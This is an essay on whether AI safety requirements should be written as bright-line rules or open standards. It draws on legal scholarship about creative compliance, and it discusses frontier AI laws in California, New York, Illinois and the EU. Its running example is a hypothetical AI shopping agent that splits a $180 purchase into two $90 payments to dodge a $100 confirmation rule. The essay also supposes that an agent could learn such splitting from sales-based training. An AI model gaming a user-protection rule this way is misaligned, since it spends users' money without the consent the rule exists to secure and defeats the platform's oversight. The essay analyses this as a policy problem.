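# Rules or standards: how to write AI safety requirements that developers will try to work around

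## Rules, standards and creative compliance

Rules and standards are the two basic forms in which a legislature, regulator or company can word a requirement. The drafter of a rule, which lawyers often call a bright-line rule, decides what it requires before anyone acts. The drafter of a standard leaves that decision to whoever later applies it to a particular case. For example, "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "drive reasonably" is a standard. Lawyers have long argued over the two forms, mostly in relation to roads, taxes and accidents. Governments and companies that write safety requirements for artificial intelligence now face the same choice, knowing that some developers will try to get around whatever they write.

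Under a speed limit of 55, a driver at 56 has broken the law and a driver at 54 has not. No other circumstance counts, as the legal scholar Korobkin explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000). Under a standard that requires a reasonable speed, a police officer and then perhaps a judge must decide whether the speed was reasonable given the rain, the traffic and the bend in the road. Drivers can read a speed limit off a sign, but under the standard they have to guess what a judge would later think, which is usually easy.

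A principle is a standard written in very general terms. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "AI systems should be safe and secure" and contrasts it with the rule "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback", a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. A developer knows whether it has used this method, but whether its system is "safe and secure" depends on somebody's judgement of how much risk is acceptable.

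Engineers also use the word "standard" for a published specification, such as a document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The term "technical standard" avoids confusion, since such a document may consist almost entirely of rules. A law can also be precise without being long. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes whether a law gets its content before or after people act from how detailed that content is. A one-line speed limit and a thousand-page tax code can both consist of rules.

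### A $180 purchase in two payments

To see what the choice between rules and standards means for AI, suppose a company runs a platform where outside developers offer AI agents to the public. These agents are programs that use an AI model to search shops, fill in forms, pay and otherwise act for their users. The platform's policy requires agents to get the user's confirmation for any single payment over $100. A user asks an agent to find a pair of lamps. The agent finds a pair for $180 and buys it with two payments of $90, without asking for confirmation. The user first sees the price on a bank statement.

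The platform could instead have required agents to get the user's confirmation before any payment the user would want to be asked about. Splitting the $180 price into smaller payments would not get around this rule, because a reviewer would ask whether this particular user would have wanted to be consulted before spending $180. But the developer would have to guess the answer for thousands of users, some of whom resent every prompt, and would learn whether it had guessed well only when someone complained.

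These two wordings sit towards the ends of a scale, and Korobkin describes how a requirement can move along it in either direction. An exception written in advance ("over $100, except for rent") makes a rule longer but leaves it a rule. A speed limit is still a rule, though a less pure one, if judges occasionally excuse a driver who sped to get a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse drivers often, and for reasons nobody could have predicted, the limit has become a standard, even if its wording has not changed.

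Standards turn into rules in much the same way. Korobkin imagines a law that landlords must provide "habitable" flats. One court decides that a flat without heating is not habitable. If later courts follow that decision without asking whether the particular flat before them was habitable, the standard now contains a rule about heating. Lists of factors fall between rules and standards. The drafter names the facts that matter but gives them no weights, so people know what a judge will consider but cannot be sure of the result.

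The same could happen to either version of the payment policy. If reviewers always decide that users would want to be asked about subscriptions, they have in effect written a rule. They could also loosen the $100 threshold by quietly waiving it for developers they trust. A policy's position on the scale therefore depends on both its text and how people apply it. A policy also doesn't need a single position. Schuett and colleagues stress that the right degree of precision can differ between requirements and change over time.

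### Where the line misses the harm

The drafter of a rule picks a fact that is easy to check and hopes it tracks the harm. Speed is a proxy for danger, for example, and the size of a payment is a proxy for whether a user would object to it. Because the match is never exact, most rules are both over-inclusive, catching conduct outside their purpose, and under-inclusive, missing conduct within it.

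Korobkin illustrates under-inclusion with a town that bans noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after ten at night, to stop revellers from keeping their neighbours awake when they could easily avoid it. A reveller can comply while playing a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbour who is trying to sleep. The reveller could easily close the window, but the rule gives no reason to do so. It may even make things worse if other revellers learn from it that 99 decibels is acceptable. Korobkin illustrates over-inclusion with a rule that every maker of some product must fit a particular safety device. A manufacturer whose design makes the device useless still has to buy and install it.

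Even before anyone tries to get round it, the $100 line requires some unneeded prompts and misses some needed ones. It requires a prompt for a $140 electricity bill that the user set up the agent to pay so as not to think about it. It requires none for a $40 payment to a swindler, or for a $15 subscription that renews for years. How much this matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park also covers an apple core that would have rotted harmlessly, but Korobkin thinks the harm is minor, since carrying an apple core home is little trouble. An unneeded prompt takes the user one tap, but many of them do more harm, because people who see enough unneeded prompts start tapping "yes" without reading.

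In theory, a standard avoids the mismatch because somebody decides each case on its own facts. In practice, Korobkin points out, judges make mistakes, and they make rough decisions when careful ones would take too much effort. The people under the standard also misjudge it. Some drive too fast without knowing it, while cautious drivers stay well below any speed a judge would object to. A developer that fears suspension from the platform may have its agent ask before buying a three-dollar coffee. Standards can therefore also be over- and under-inclusive, but the fault arises when people apply or try to anticipate them, and it is harder to see from the text.

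### Creative compliance

Rules would miss some of their targets even if everybody obeyed them in good faith, and the problem grows when people with money and good lawyers look for the gaps. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who study how businesses use law, gave this practice its usual name, creative compliance. It means arranging one's conduct to meet the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* (Cornut St-Pierre, 2019) takes the phrase to "comply creatively" from their 1991 article. McBarnet and Whelan connected the practice with formalism, a style of regulation that relies on precise rules and literal reading.

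McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, compares creative compliance with three other responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), some pay reluctantly (capitulative compliance), and some hide their cash and take it abroad (non-compliance). Creative compliers have their lawyers restructure their affairs so that the tax no longer seems to apply. In McBarnet's account, this requires both an ambiguous law and a particular attitude, in which people treat the law as material to work on rather than as a legitimate policy to carry out.

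Creative compliance uses several kinds of material. One is a gap in the rules, where people can ask "where does it say I can't do that?" When the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on household fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax as a business may, and sold hot water back to the institution. Because water carried no VAT, neither the company nor the institution bore the tax.

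Firms can also use exemptions and tight definitions to avoid a rule's purpose while obeying its wording. British employers pay national insurance contributions, a payroll tax, on wages. Financial firms began to pay large bonuses in shares, which were exempt and which staff could sell at once. The government extended the charge to payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. The firms then switched to fine wine, which was also easy to sell but was not traded on a recognised exchange.

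Numerical thresholds are the most convenient rules for creative compliance, and McBarnet's best-known example, from joint research with Whelan on accounting, involves one. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in the group's accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. To avoid this, A would divide B's shares into two equal classes, keep one and place the other with its bank, which left A owning exactly half. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, so A did not control the board's composition. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A ran B while keeping B's debts out of the group's accounts. Well-known companies routinely used this "orphan subsidiary" in the 1980s.

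If the developer in the invented case wrote a routine that splits any price over $100 into smaller amounts to avoid losing sales to confirmation prompts, it worked around the $100 threshold much as those companies worked around the 50% threshold.

### What creative compliance is not

The same two charges of $90 can have quite different histories, and only some of them are creative compliance.

Breach is the easiest to distinguish from creative compliance, at least at first. An agent that makes a single $180 payment without asking anyone has plainly broken the rule. A developer that splits the payment can argue that neither part was over $100, and McBarnet treats the existence of such an argument as the essence of creative compliance. The argument may be bad: a reviewer at the platform could well hold that "single payment" means everything the user pays for a single purchase, in which case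 the split was a breach all along. Whether a scheme is lawful stays open until somebody contests it and a court decides, and often nobody contests it. Even a losing argument is useful, because a tax scheme can fail in court without anyone branding its users as fraudsters. McBarnet has called this "fraud insurance".

Tax lawyers draw the same boundary, using "avoidance" for schemes that claim to be lawful and "evasion" for unlawful ones. Cornut St-Pierre notes that some critics do not separate the two, because they have the same aim and effect. McBarnet also finds the line less clear than its users suggest, and cites a warning from Australia's tax commissioner that some aggressive schemes were edging into fraud.

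Honest error can leave exactly the same trace. Suppose the shop bills each lamp as it ships, and the developer took "payment" to mean one charge on a card. The developer read an ordinary word in an ordinary way and was not trying to evade the rule. Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, argues that such differences in reading are normal, and that people who sincerely think they comply may look to the regulator like people gaming the rules. The point is hard to dispute, although the evidence offered for it is slight: an informal survey of half a dozen colleagues, whose understandings of one tax deduction rule differed noticeably.

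A standard leaves more room for this kind of error, and the errors tend to favour whoever is interpreting it. Korobkin cites experiments in which researchers assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the facts of a lawsuit. Each group thought the facts favoured its own side. A developer that earns a commission on each sale will find it easy to believe sincerely that its users would rather not be asked.

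Drafters also fail to foresee some conduct. Suppose the agent rents computing time at two dollars a minute for an hour and a half. The ninety charges total $180, but each is far below $100. The drafters had ordinary shopping in mind, so their wording does not fit this case, even though nobody has misread the rule or tried to avoid it. McBarnet accepts that new practices can leave the law behind in this way, but adds that people also create new practices to get round it. A developer that noticed the gap and moved all its purchases to metered billing would be practising creative compliance.

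Not every change of conduct that a rule provokes is a dodge, either. A developer might respond to the $100 line by having its agent look for cheaper lamps. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, a UCLA Law Review article that uses "evasion" in a broad sense, offers a useful test, which is whether the new conduct offends the law's purpose as much as the old conduct did. If it doesn't, the law may have worked. Buying cheaper lamps passes this test because the user keeps a say over every large payment, but splitting a payment into two instalments of $90 fails it.

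Meers and colleagues (2023) describe the reverse of creative compliance, which they call "creative non-compliance". They found that some people who broke Britain's COVID-19 lockdown restrictions justified it by appeal to the spirit of the law, even where they thought they had broken its letter. The same justification might apply to an AI agent that buys a $120 train ticket without a confirmation prompt, seconds after its user typed "yes, buy that one".

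To tell these cases apart, a platform needs evidence beyond the bank statement of why the payments took the form they did, such as the developer's code, its instructions to the agent or messages among its staff. Even that may not be enough, because an agent could learn to split payments from training that rewarded completed sales, without anyone at the developer planning or noticing it. McBarnet based the concept of creative compliance on people's attitude to the law, and it is not obvious whose attitude would count in such a case.

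### Laws for frontier developers, contracts for agent developers

Requirements for AI come in two layers, and the person who drafts a rule or a standard has different powers in each.

The upper layer is law, which here binds frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York enacted such laws in late 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois law covers models that bring in more than $500 million a year and take massive computing power to train, Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their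 models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Legislatures write these laws, but developers, officials and courts also shape what they require. California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). This framework is the developer's own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks, so the company writes some of the commitments the public will hold it to. The company is also the first to interpret the law, since it must decide what to do before any official reviews its conduct. The state's Attorney General then chooses which cases to bring, and the courts make the final interpretation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Department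 of Technology may recommend changes to key definitions, such as that of a "frontier model". The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, according to the bill's official digest, hosted by CalMatters.

SB 53 also mixes rules and standards within a single duty. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The deadlines are rules, but "imminent" is a standard. Applying it takes judgement, and a developer that wants the longer deadline has a reason to decide that a danger is not imminent.

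The lower layer is contract. An agent developer must accept a platform's policies to reach its users. The platform's operator writes those policies and can usually change them at short notice. Its reviewers interpret them, and it enforces them by refusing an agent, removing it or closing the developer's account. A developer can sometimes sue over the contract, but the operator decides most disputes itself. This lets the operator close loopholes quickly, but gives the developer little protection against a reviewer who reads an open standard strangely. The user, whose $180 was at stake, has no say in the process.

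The lamps fall in the lower layer. The three state laws address larger harms, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The layers overlap when a frontier developer runs its own agent platform, because the company then answers to the Attorney General for its models while policing the small firms that build on them.

Drafters in both layers must decide how to handle creative compliance, and *Good Faith and Law Evasion* finds serious faults in the usual responses: tolerating it, adding one narrow rule after another, or adopting standards so broad that they catch too much. Supporters of bright-line rules would keep the $100 line, and redraw it if splitting payments became common, so that developers know in advance what they may do and reviewers cannot invent the requirement afterwards. Supporters of open standards would require confirmation for any payment the user would want to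 be asked about, arguing that precise wording shows developers how to get around it. Others would keep the line for everyday use and add an anti-avoidance clause, a standard that lets the platform disregard arrangements made to defeat the rule's purpose. The platform could then treat two payments of $90 as one of $180. Schuett and colleagues, who write about frontier developers, would have regulators start mainly with principles and close oversight, then add precise rules as they learn which ones would work.

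## The case for bright-line rules

Supporters of bright-line rules first argue that a developer should know before shipping what it must do to comply. Under the $100 rule, a developer can code the check in an afternoon. The open standard leaves the developer to guess, and a reviewer who later disagrees may suspend its account. The developer then loses its income over a requirement that nobody had settled when it wrote the code.

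Lawyers call this a lack of fair notice, and American courts have sometimes stopped officials from punishing people who had no such notice. Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* cites the case of an Oregon dentist. The state's dental board had no grounds to revoke his or her licence for "unprofessional conduct", because the statute did not define the phrase and no rule forbade what the dentist had done. A platform's operator is a private company, so such doctrines mostly don't apply to it, but the unfairness to a suspended developer is much the same.

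A clear line also limits the power of whoever applies it. In another of Diver's cases, a judge barred a liquor licensing board from turning down further applications until it had written rules spelling out its "public interest" test. Without such rules, an applicant can hardly tell a principled refusal from a grudge. Clear rules also help with equal treatment, because they settle in advance which people count as alike and make the result depend less on who decides. Two developers with the same code should get the same answer, even from different reviewers. But consistent application guarantees little about the content of the rule. Diver imagines a rule that nobody whose surname ends in a vowel may be a pilot, which officials could apply with perfect consistency.

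Bright-line rules are also easier to check. A short script can search a payment log for charges over $100 that lack a confirmation, but no script can reliably find the payments that users would have wanted to be asked about. Diver expects precise wording to be especially useful where people can easily hide a breach, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. His point applies fairly well to agents, since they spend money where nobody is watching.

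The case for bright-line rules holds only if someone checks for violations. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, Almendares and Gilbert (2021) model a state that sometimes lacks the capacity to enforce its laws. When it leaves a rule unenforced, people get a fairly clear signal that it lacks that capacity, and they can get away with breaking the law to some extent. Inaction under a standard is harder to interpret, and that uncertainty may keep people complying. A platform that publishes a $100 threshold and never checks its logs might therefore do worse than one with a vague policy.

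### Counting the cases

Kaplow's 1992 model treats much of this as a comparison of costs, starting with the cost of drafting. Whoever writes the $100 rule has to find out which payments users object to, choose a figure, and defend it against everyone who wanted a different one. This work costs D_r. Drafting a standard costs less, D_s, because the drafter leaves the hardest questions for later.

Those questions then come up again and again. Each time a developer works out what the standard requires of its agent, or a reviewer judges an agent against it, somebody bears a cost, a_s. Under a rule the same task costs a_r, which is usually smaller because the answer is there to look up. If people apply the requirement n times, the rule costs D_r + n × a_r in total and the standard costs D_s + n × a_s. The rule is cheaper when

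D_r − D_s < n(a_s − a_r)

The extra cost of drafting the rule has to be less than the amount it saves per application multiplied by the number of applications.

These figures are illustrative and do not come from Kaplow. Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to draft and a standard costs 10,000, while each application costs 1 under the rule and 10 under the standard. The rule costs 90,000 more to draft but saves 9 per application, so it breaks even after 10,000 applications.

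| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,010,000 |

A platform with 50,000 agents reaches the bottom row if, for each agent, the developer reads the policy once and a reviewer applies it once. On these figures, the standard would cost about five times as much as the rule. But if a law binds five companies and each consults it 20 times a year for ten years, it is applied 1,000 times, and the standard is much cheaper.

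Even with so few companies, a rule can be worth drafting if the standard is expensive to apply. A frontier developer deciding whether a model poses an "unreasonable" risk may need weeks of work from lawyers and engineers. If applying the standard cost 1,000 each time and applying the rule cost 100, the break-even point would fall to 100 cases, which five companies would reach within a year. A rule is harder to justify if AI changes so fast that the drafters have to start again every year, because they then pay the 100,000 every year and have fewer cases to spread it over.

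Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) explains that when finding out is expensive, people with little to gain from an activity may give it up, even though the law might have allowed it. Those with a lot to gain may go ahead and hope for the best, and only the people in between pay for advice. On the platform, a student with a hobby project might drop payments altogether, and a start-up that earns large commissions might ship its agent without asking anyone, with neither responding to what users want.

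This is the main argument that rules help small developers, who have no lawyer to predict what a reviewer will think. But Kaplow was writing there about detailed laws, and the same reasoning counts against a 400-page rulebook. Kaplow thinks such detail does little harm when it concerns only specialists. If a law sets out complicated routes for hazardous cargo, most drivers can ignore it, and the firms that carry such cargo every week will learn it. Likewise, a long policy on share-trading agents would not burden someone whose agent buys lamps. Detail hurts small developers when it concerns something nearly every agent does, such as making payments.

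Like Korobkin, Kaplow doubts that whoever applies a standard will weigh every relevant fact, since that would take almost unlimited time and money. A tax code, for example, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay. A reviewer who has ten minutes for each agent will probably use a rule of thumb that developers won't know.

A law's content can be settled in advance even if its wording is imprecise. Suppose a law forbids the release of "hazardous" substances, and everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. Kaplow would treat that law as essentially a rule. A platform could get some of the same benefit by keeping its open wording and publishing decisions on a few hundred typical purchases, but it would then have to do much of the drafting work that the standard was supposed to save.

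### How precise a rule should be

Kaplow's formula assumes a particular rule, but a drafter has to choose among many possible rules. Diver suggests judging them by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people who must use them, accessible if those people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the drafter wanted.

Diver applies this to the question of when airline pilots should retire. One version forbids flying after the sixtieth birthday. It is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many pilots who are fit to fly. A second forbids flying by anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", which looks faithful to the purpose but means different things to different people. A third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. It might separate safe pilots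 from dangerous ones quite accurately, but it is hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem. If "reasonably healthy" pilots may continue after 60, the vagueness returns, and if only those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes may continue, the test has little to do with flying.

Drafters can also misjudge a text by looking only at its words. If every pilot understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the first two versions would be equally transparent. Diver therefore proposes an experiment that a platform could easily copy. The platform would give a sample of developers a set of invented purchases and ask which ones need a prompt. The share of answers matching the platform's intent would measure congruence, the developers' agreement with one another would measure transparency, and their response time would measure accessibility. Diver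 considers these only rough and expensive proxies, but they would still be better evidence than the drafter's own opinion of the wording.

Diver chooses between versions of a rule by comparing their effects on compliance, the harm from catching too much or too little, and the costs of making and applying the rule. The best degree of precision depends on which of these matters most. Where officials handle a great many disputes, the cost of applying the rule tends to matter most, which favours bright lines. Of four American agencies whose penalties Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. Large and scattered enforcement staffs also favour bright lines, because their superiors cannot watch them closely. A platform that employs hundreds of reviewers fits both conditions.

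The retirement rule for airline pilots shows that a crude line can be defensible. The US Federal Aviation Administration set the age limit at 60 in 1959, while conceding that the data did not support any specific age. The pilots' union challenged the rule in court and lost, then lobbied until Congress ordered a study. In 1981 the study panel found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age, but it recommended keeping the rule because none of the tests it examined could predict a pilot's decline well enough to replace age.

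By 1983 between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year, and under an open standard many could have demanded a hearing. Against the rule, training a replacement cost about $250,000 by the union's estimate. Diver found the two hard to weigh and concluded that even a modest saving in hearings was enough to favour the rule. That conclusion depends heavily on there being no better test than age. A platform with records of millions of purchases might well find a better test than a flat $100, such as whether the user has bought from the seller before.

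Diver reached the opposite conclusion about bank licences. In the 1970s the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks in the United States, received only about 120 formal applications a year and decided them centrally under very vague criteria. Staff of a Senate committee complained in 1980 that the vagueness exposed the process to charges of favouritism, and noted that the Comptroller's own reviewers often disagreed. Diver still defended the vague criteria because a new bank's chances depend on many things that vary from town to town, so a simple test would often be wrong. A government deciding whether a handful of frontier developers may release their models would be in a similar position. A platform admitting thousands of shopping agents is more like an office that issues driving licences, where Diver expects the number of cases to favour clear criteria.

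### When the company moves first

Few cases and complicated facts both seem to favour standards for frontier developers, but that conclusion is less certain if regulators can't find out what compliance would cost. Kaplow's 1992 analysis assumes that they can, at some expense, whereas the economic model in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) assumes that only the company knows.

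In their model, a regulator must decide whether to require a precaution that benefits the public by a known amount. The precaution costs some companies less than that benefit and others more, but the regulator must set the same requirement for all of them. With a rule, the regulator sets the requirement before companies act, based on its best guess about their costs. With a standard, companies act first. The regulator then infers what it can about their costs from what they did, and sets the requirement. A company that did too little must add the precaution afterwards, at extra cost. The running example is the capital that a bank must hold as a cushion against losses.

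Standards can fail when one company is large enough to influence the outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a frontier developer could build a safeguard into a model before training it. The safeguard is worth 75 to the public and costs the company either 10 or 100. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that it costs 10. Adding it after training costs a further 70. Under a rule requiring the safeguard, the expected cost is 28, so society gains 47 on average. Under a standard, the company trains the model without the safeguard because it knows the regulator will not require it later. Adding it would by then cost at least 80, which is more than the 75 it is worth, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not insist on it, and society gains nothing.

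The rule has an advantage here because the regulator has committed itself to enforcing it. Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator would enforce an announced rule even against a company for which the precaution turned out to be wasteful, because backing down might harm the regulator in other ways. A government that tends to grant extensions to its largest AI companies would lose much of this advantage. But in Kotowski and colleagues' model, a standard does better than a rule for a single large company when late changes are moderately expensive, because the company may then start out careful and drop the precaution only if its costs are high.

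When there are many small companies, no single one can sway the regulator by holding back. Companies with low costs may take the precaution early and those with high costs may not, so the regulator learns from the proportion that do. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where the precaution is worth 0.5 per company, the best rule produces a net gain of zero and the standard a gain of 0.076. This works only if late changes are cheap, as they often are for an agent developer, who can add a prompt in the next update.

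The two models therefore have opposite implications. Kaplow's focus on the number of cases favours rules on the platform and standards for the few frontier developers, but private information strengthens the argument for rules where the companies are few and large. On the platform, the number of cases probably matters more, because a standard must be applied anew to each agent. For frontier developers, the answer depends more on how hard a safeguard is to add late. A developer can easily supply a missing document, so little is lost by using a standard for documentation. A safeguard that requires retraining the model is a much better candidate for a rule announced in advance.

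### The gaming objection

This model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out rule avoidance by design, so a company facing a rule can only comply. Real companies can also avoid the rule, as the split payment for the lamps shows, and Weisbach had earlier based a reply to Kaplow on avoidance. Diver argues that clear rules discourage people from trying to escape them because officials can enforce them so easily. That is plausible for people who hide a breach, but a developer that splits a payment in two has nothing to hide, and a clearer line makes it easier for the developer to stay on the right side.

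Defenders of rules can reply that drafters can close a gap once they see it. The platform could require confirmation when payments to one seller exceed $100 within 24 hours. This would cover both the two $90 payments and the computing time rented by the minute. But it would also require confirmation from someone who orders $40 of groceries from the same shop three times in a day, and a developer could still avoid it by spreading the instalments over two days. Kaplow accepts that such schemes may make complicated law unavoidable, but adds that the complication can be worthwhile if it stops people from devising new schemes.

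In the earlier figures, the rule saved 810,000 at 100,000 applications, so if each patch cost 20,000 to draft, the platform could issue 40 before it lost the saving. This estimate leaves out the harm done while each gap stays open, which Diver counts among the costs of amending a rule. A platform might close a gap within a week, but a legislature can take a year or more, and a developer cannot recall a model from everyone who has already downloaded it. Patching therefore works much better for platform policies than for statutes. Even when amendments are quick, people can keep finding new workarounds for some time, as British tax officials found when employers moved from paying bonuses in shares to paying them in fine wine.

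A rule may also achieve most of its aim even if some developers game it, since most don't want to cheat their users and splitting payments takes some effort. If users' agents make 10,000 purchases over $100 in a month and developers split 300 of them into smaller payments, users are still asked to approve the other 97%. But developers have the most reason to split payments that users would refuse, so those 300 might include half of all the purchases the rule was meant to stop. Competition can make splitting more common, because a developer that loses sales to a rival that does it will be tempted to do the same. The record of thresholds in accounting, chip exports and AI training can help show how far this goes in practice.

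Perhaps the best reply is that a visible gap does less damage than hidden discretion. A user who finds two charges of $90 can read the policy, see how the developer got round it and ask the platform to change it. If a reviewer had quietly excused a favoured developer under an open standard, the user would have nothing in the policy to point to. Outsiders can also measure how often developers use a gap in a rule, by counting payments just below $100, but they cannot measure a reviewer's leniency this way.

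A bright line still leaves some discretion, since somebody has to choose which breaches to pursue. Diver notes that agencies have internal rules for this, which occasionally contradict the published ones. A platform with an open standard could also make its discretion visible by publishing its decisions and reasons. A gap that users can see is also visible to every developer looking for one, so the platform has to close it promptly. The operator may not want to if it takes a commission on the split sales.

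## The case for open standards

Supporters of open standards doubt that patching rules can ever keep up with developers who want to get around them. A developer that reads "no single payment over $100 without the user's confirmation" learns what reviewers will check, and so what it can safely change. Splitting the $180 price into smaller payments takes a few lines of code. If the platform then counts all payments to one seller within 24 hours, the shop can open a second account and sell one lamp from each. If the platform counts related sellers together, somebody has to define "related", and the developer can read that definition too and look for a way around it.

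None of these changes helps the developer under the open standard, because a user who minds spending $180 without being asked minds it just as much when the money is split into two payments or sent to two accounts. Showing the prompt is therefore the easiest way to comply.

This works only if somebody enforces the standard. If splitting the price earns the developer a $9 commission it would otherwise have lost, and reviewers catch one such purchase in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $900 to make splitting unprofitable. A platform that never checks purchases leaves the incentive in place, however well it words the policy.

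### Form and substance

McBarnet and Whelan made the general argument in their 1991 article *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*. In the definition that Picciotto quotes from it, formalist regulators use precise rules, read them literally, and look at the legal form of a transaction. Creative compliance depends on this focus on legal form. To set up an orphan subsidiary, lawyers changed the form of its ownership and left the parent company running the business. If the legal test had been who really ran the business, the parent would have had to give up control to keep the debts out of its accounts.

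*Formalism* (Schauer 1988) argues that the language of a rule sometimes can and should restrict whoever applies it. A reviewer who is allowed to look past the form of a payment may also find whatever he or she wants to find. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) sets aside the usual arguments from certainty as frequently overstated, and treats rules mainly as a way of allocating power. In the dispute over the lamps, the $100 line gives power to the developer, who decides how to arrange a purchase that the reviewer then has to accept, while the open wording lets the reviewer decide. It is not obvious that this power is safer with an operator that takes a commission on every sale.

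### When principles are more certain than rules

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that principles can give more certainty than rules. According to his theory, rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and no great economic interests are involved, while principles tend to give more when the conduct is complex and changing and large interests are at stake.

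The argument for open standards is that a body of rules becomes harder to understand as it grows. Companies with good advisers build complicated schemes to get around the rules, which Braithwaite elsewhere calls "contrived complexity", and legislators respond by adding more rules. Each rule may be clear, but people can no longer tell what all of them together require. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, likewise argues that beyond a certain point added complexity makes legal requirements less certain. Braithwaite proposes making the general principle binding and the detailed rules under it non-binding, and having regulators, companies and their advisers talk often enough that they interpret the principle the same way.

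Rules can multiply even when nobody is trying to avoid them. Pinder, in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, describes how Australia let businesses deduct the cost of long-lived assets. The 1936 tax act covered plant. Over the next 60 years Parliament added separate schemes for items such as buildings, film copyrights and telephone connections to rural land, until there were more than 30. One principle could have covered them by spreading each cost over the years in which the spending brings a benefit. Pinder worked for the Treasury, which was promoting this style of drafting, and later assessments are more reserved. *Improving (not perfecting) tax legislation* concedes that the style has not yet been a total success but recommends persevering with it. Kinsella examined four areas of Australian tax law, reached different conclusions about them, and saw a role for both detailed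 rules and principles.

The best evidence on consistency comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia began to inspect its homes against 31 broad standards, such as whether residents had a "homelike environment". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected inspectors to apply such vague wording inconsistently. They sent an experienced nurse into each of a sample of 50 homes alongside the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team separately gave each standard one of three grades. They agreed on "homelike environment" in 88% of homes, and in 94% after comparing notes. The correlation between their total scores was 0.93.

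American inspectors then applied more than 500 federal rules, and in most states over a thousand once state rules were added. When two teams inspected the same 21 homes in Tennessee a day apart, the second team cited only 25% of the rules that the first had cited. State and federal inspectors in Wisconsin agreed on 8% of the faults they found. Agreement was higher, at 58%, in a study in three states. The American figures count only faults, while the Australian figures also count grades of "met", so the gap looks larger than it is. But the Australian raters agreed about as often on failures as on passes, so easy passes don't explain their consistency.

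Braithwaite and Braithwaite based their explanation on about a hundred inspections they watched in the two countries. Nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors first decided that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. They might find one, three or none. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its dietary problems looked too serious to check in the time available. Two weeks later, a dietician failed the home on many of those rules. The long list gave inspectors more discretion because they could choose which rules to cite. Australian teams, by contrast, discussed all 31 standards in turn after each visit.

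This is good evidence against having a thousand rules, but weaker evidence against having a single $100 line, which a reviewer can easily remember. The study also measured whether inspectors agreed, not whether homes had found ways round the requirements. The Australian system had help that few regulators get. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards together, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Even so, Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states.

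Frontier AI development easily meets Braithwaite's first conditions because it is complex, fast-moving and worth a great deal of money. Shared understanding is harder to achieve. A regulator could meet the few frontier developers every month, but they might still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. On the platform, paying for lamps is fairly simple, so under Braithwaite's own theory the $100 line may be the better choice there, at least until commissions make splitting worthwhile. Most of the people behind 50,000 shopping agents will never meet a reviewer or take a course.

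### Whose predictions count

*The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* (Raban, 2010) gives another argument against the idea that bright lines are more predictable. Lawyers find clear rules predictable because they start with known facts and ask how the law applies. Everyone else acts before the facts are known, usually without looking up the rule, and wants to know what will happen to them.

Raban's clearest example is a Michigan insurance case from 2005. A statute barred customers from recovering losses incurred more than a year before they sued. One insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before refusing the claim. The customer sued, and the court allowed only the losses from the year before the suit, explaining that people must be able to rely on clear words. A lawyer could have predicted that ruling from the statute, but hardly any customer would expect to have to sue an insurer that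 had not yet refused their claim.

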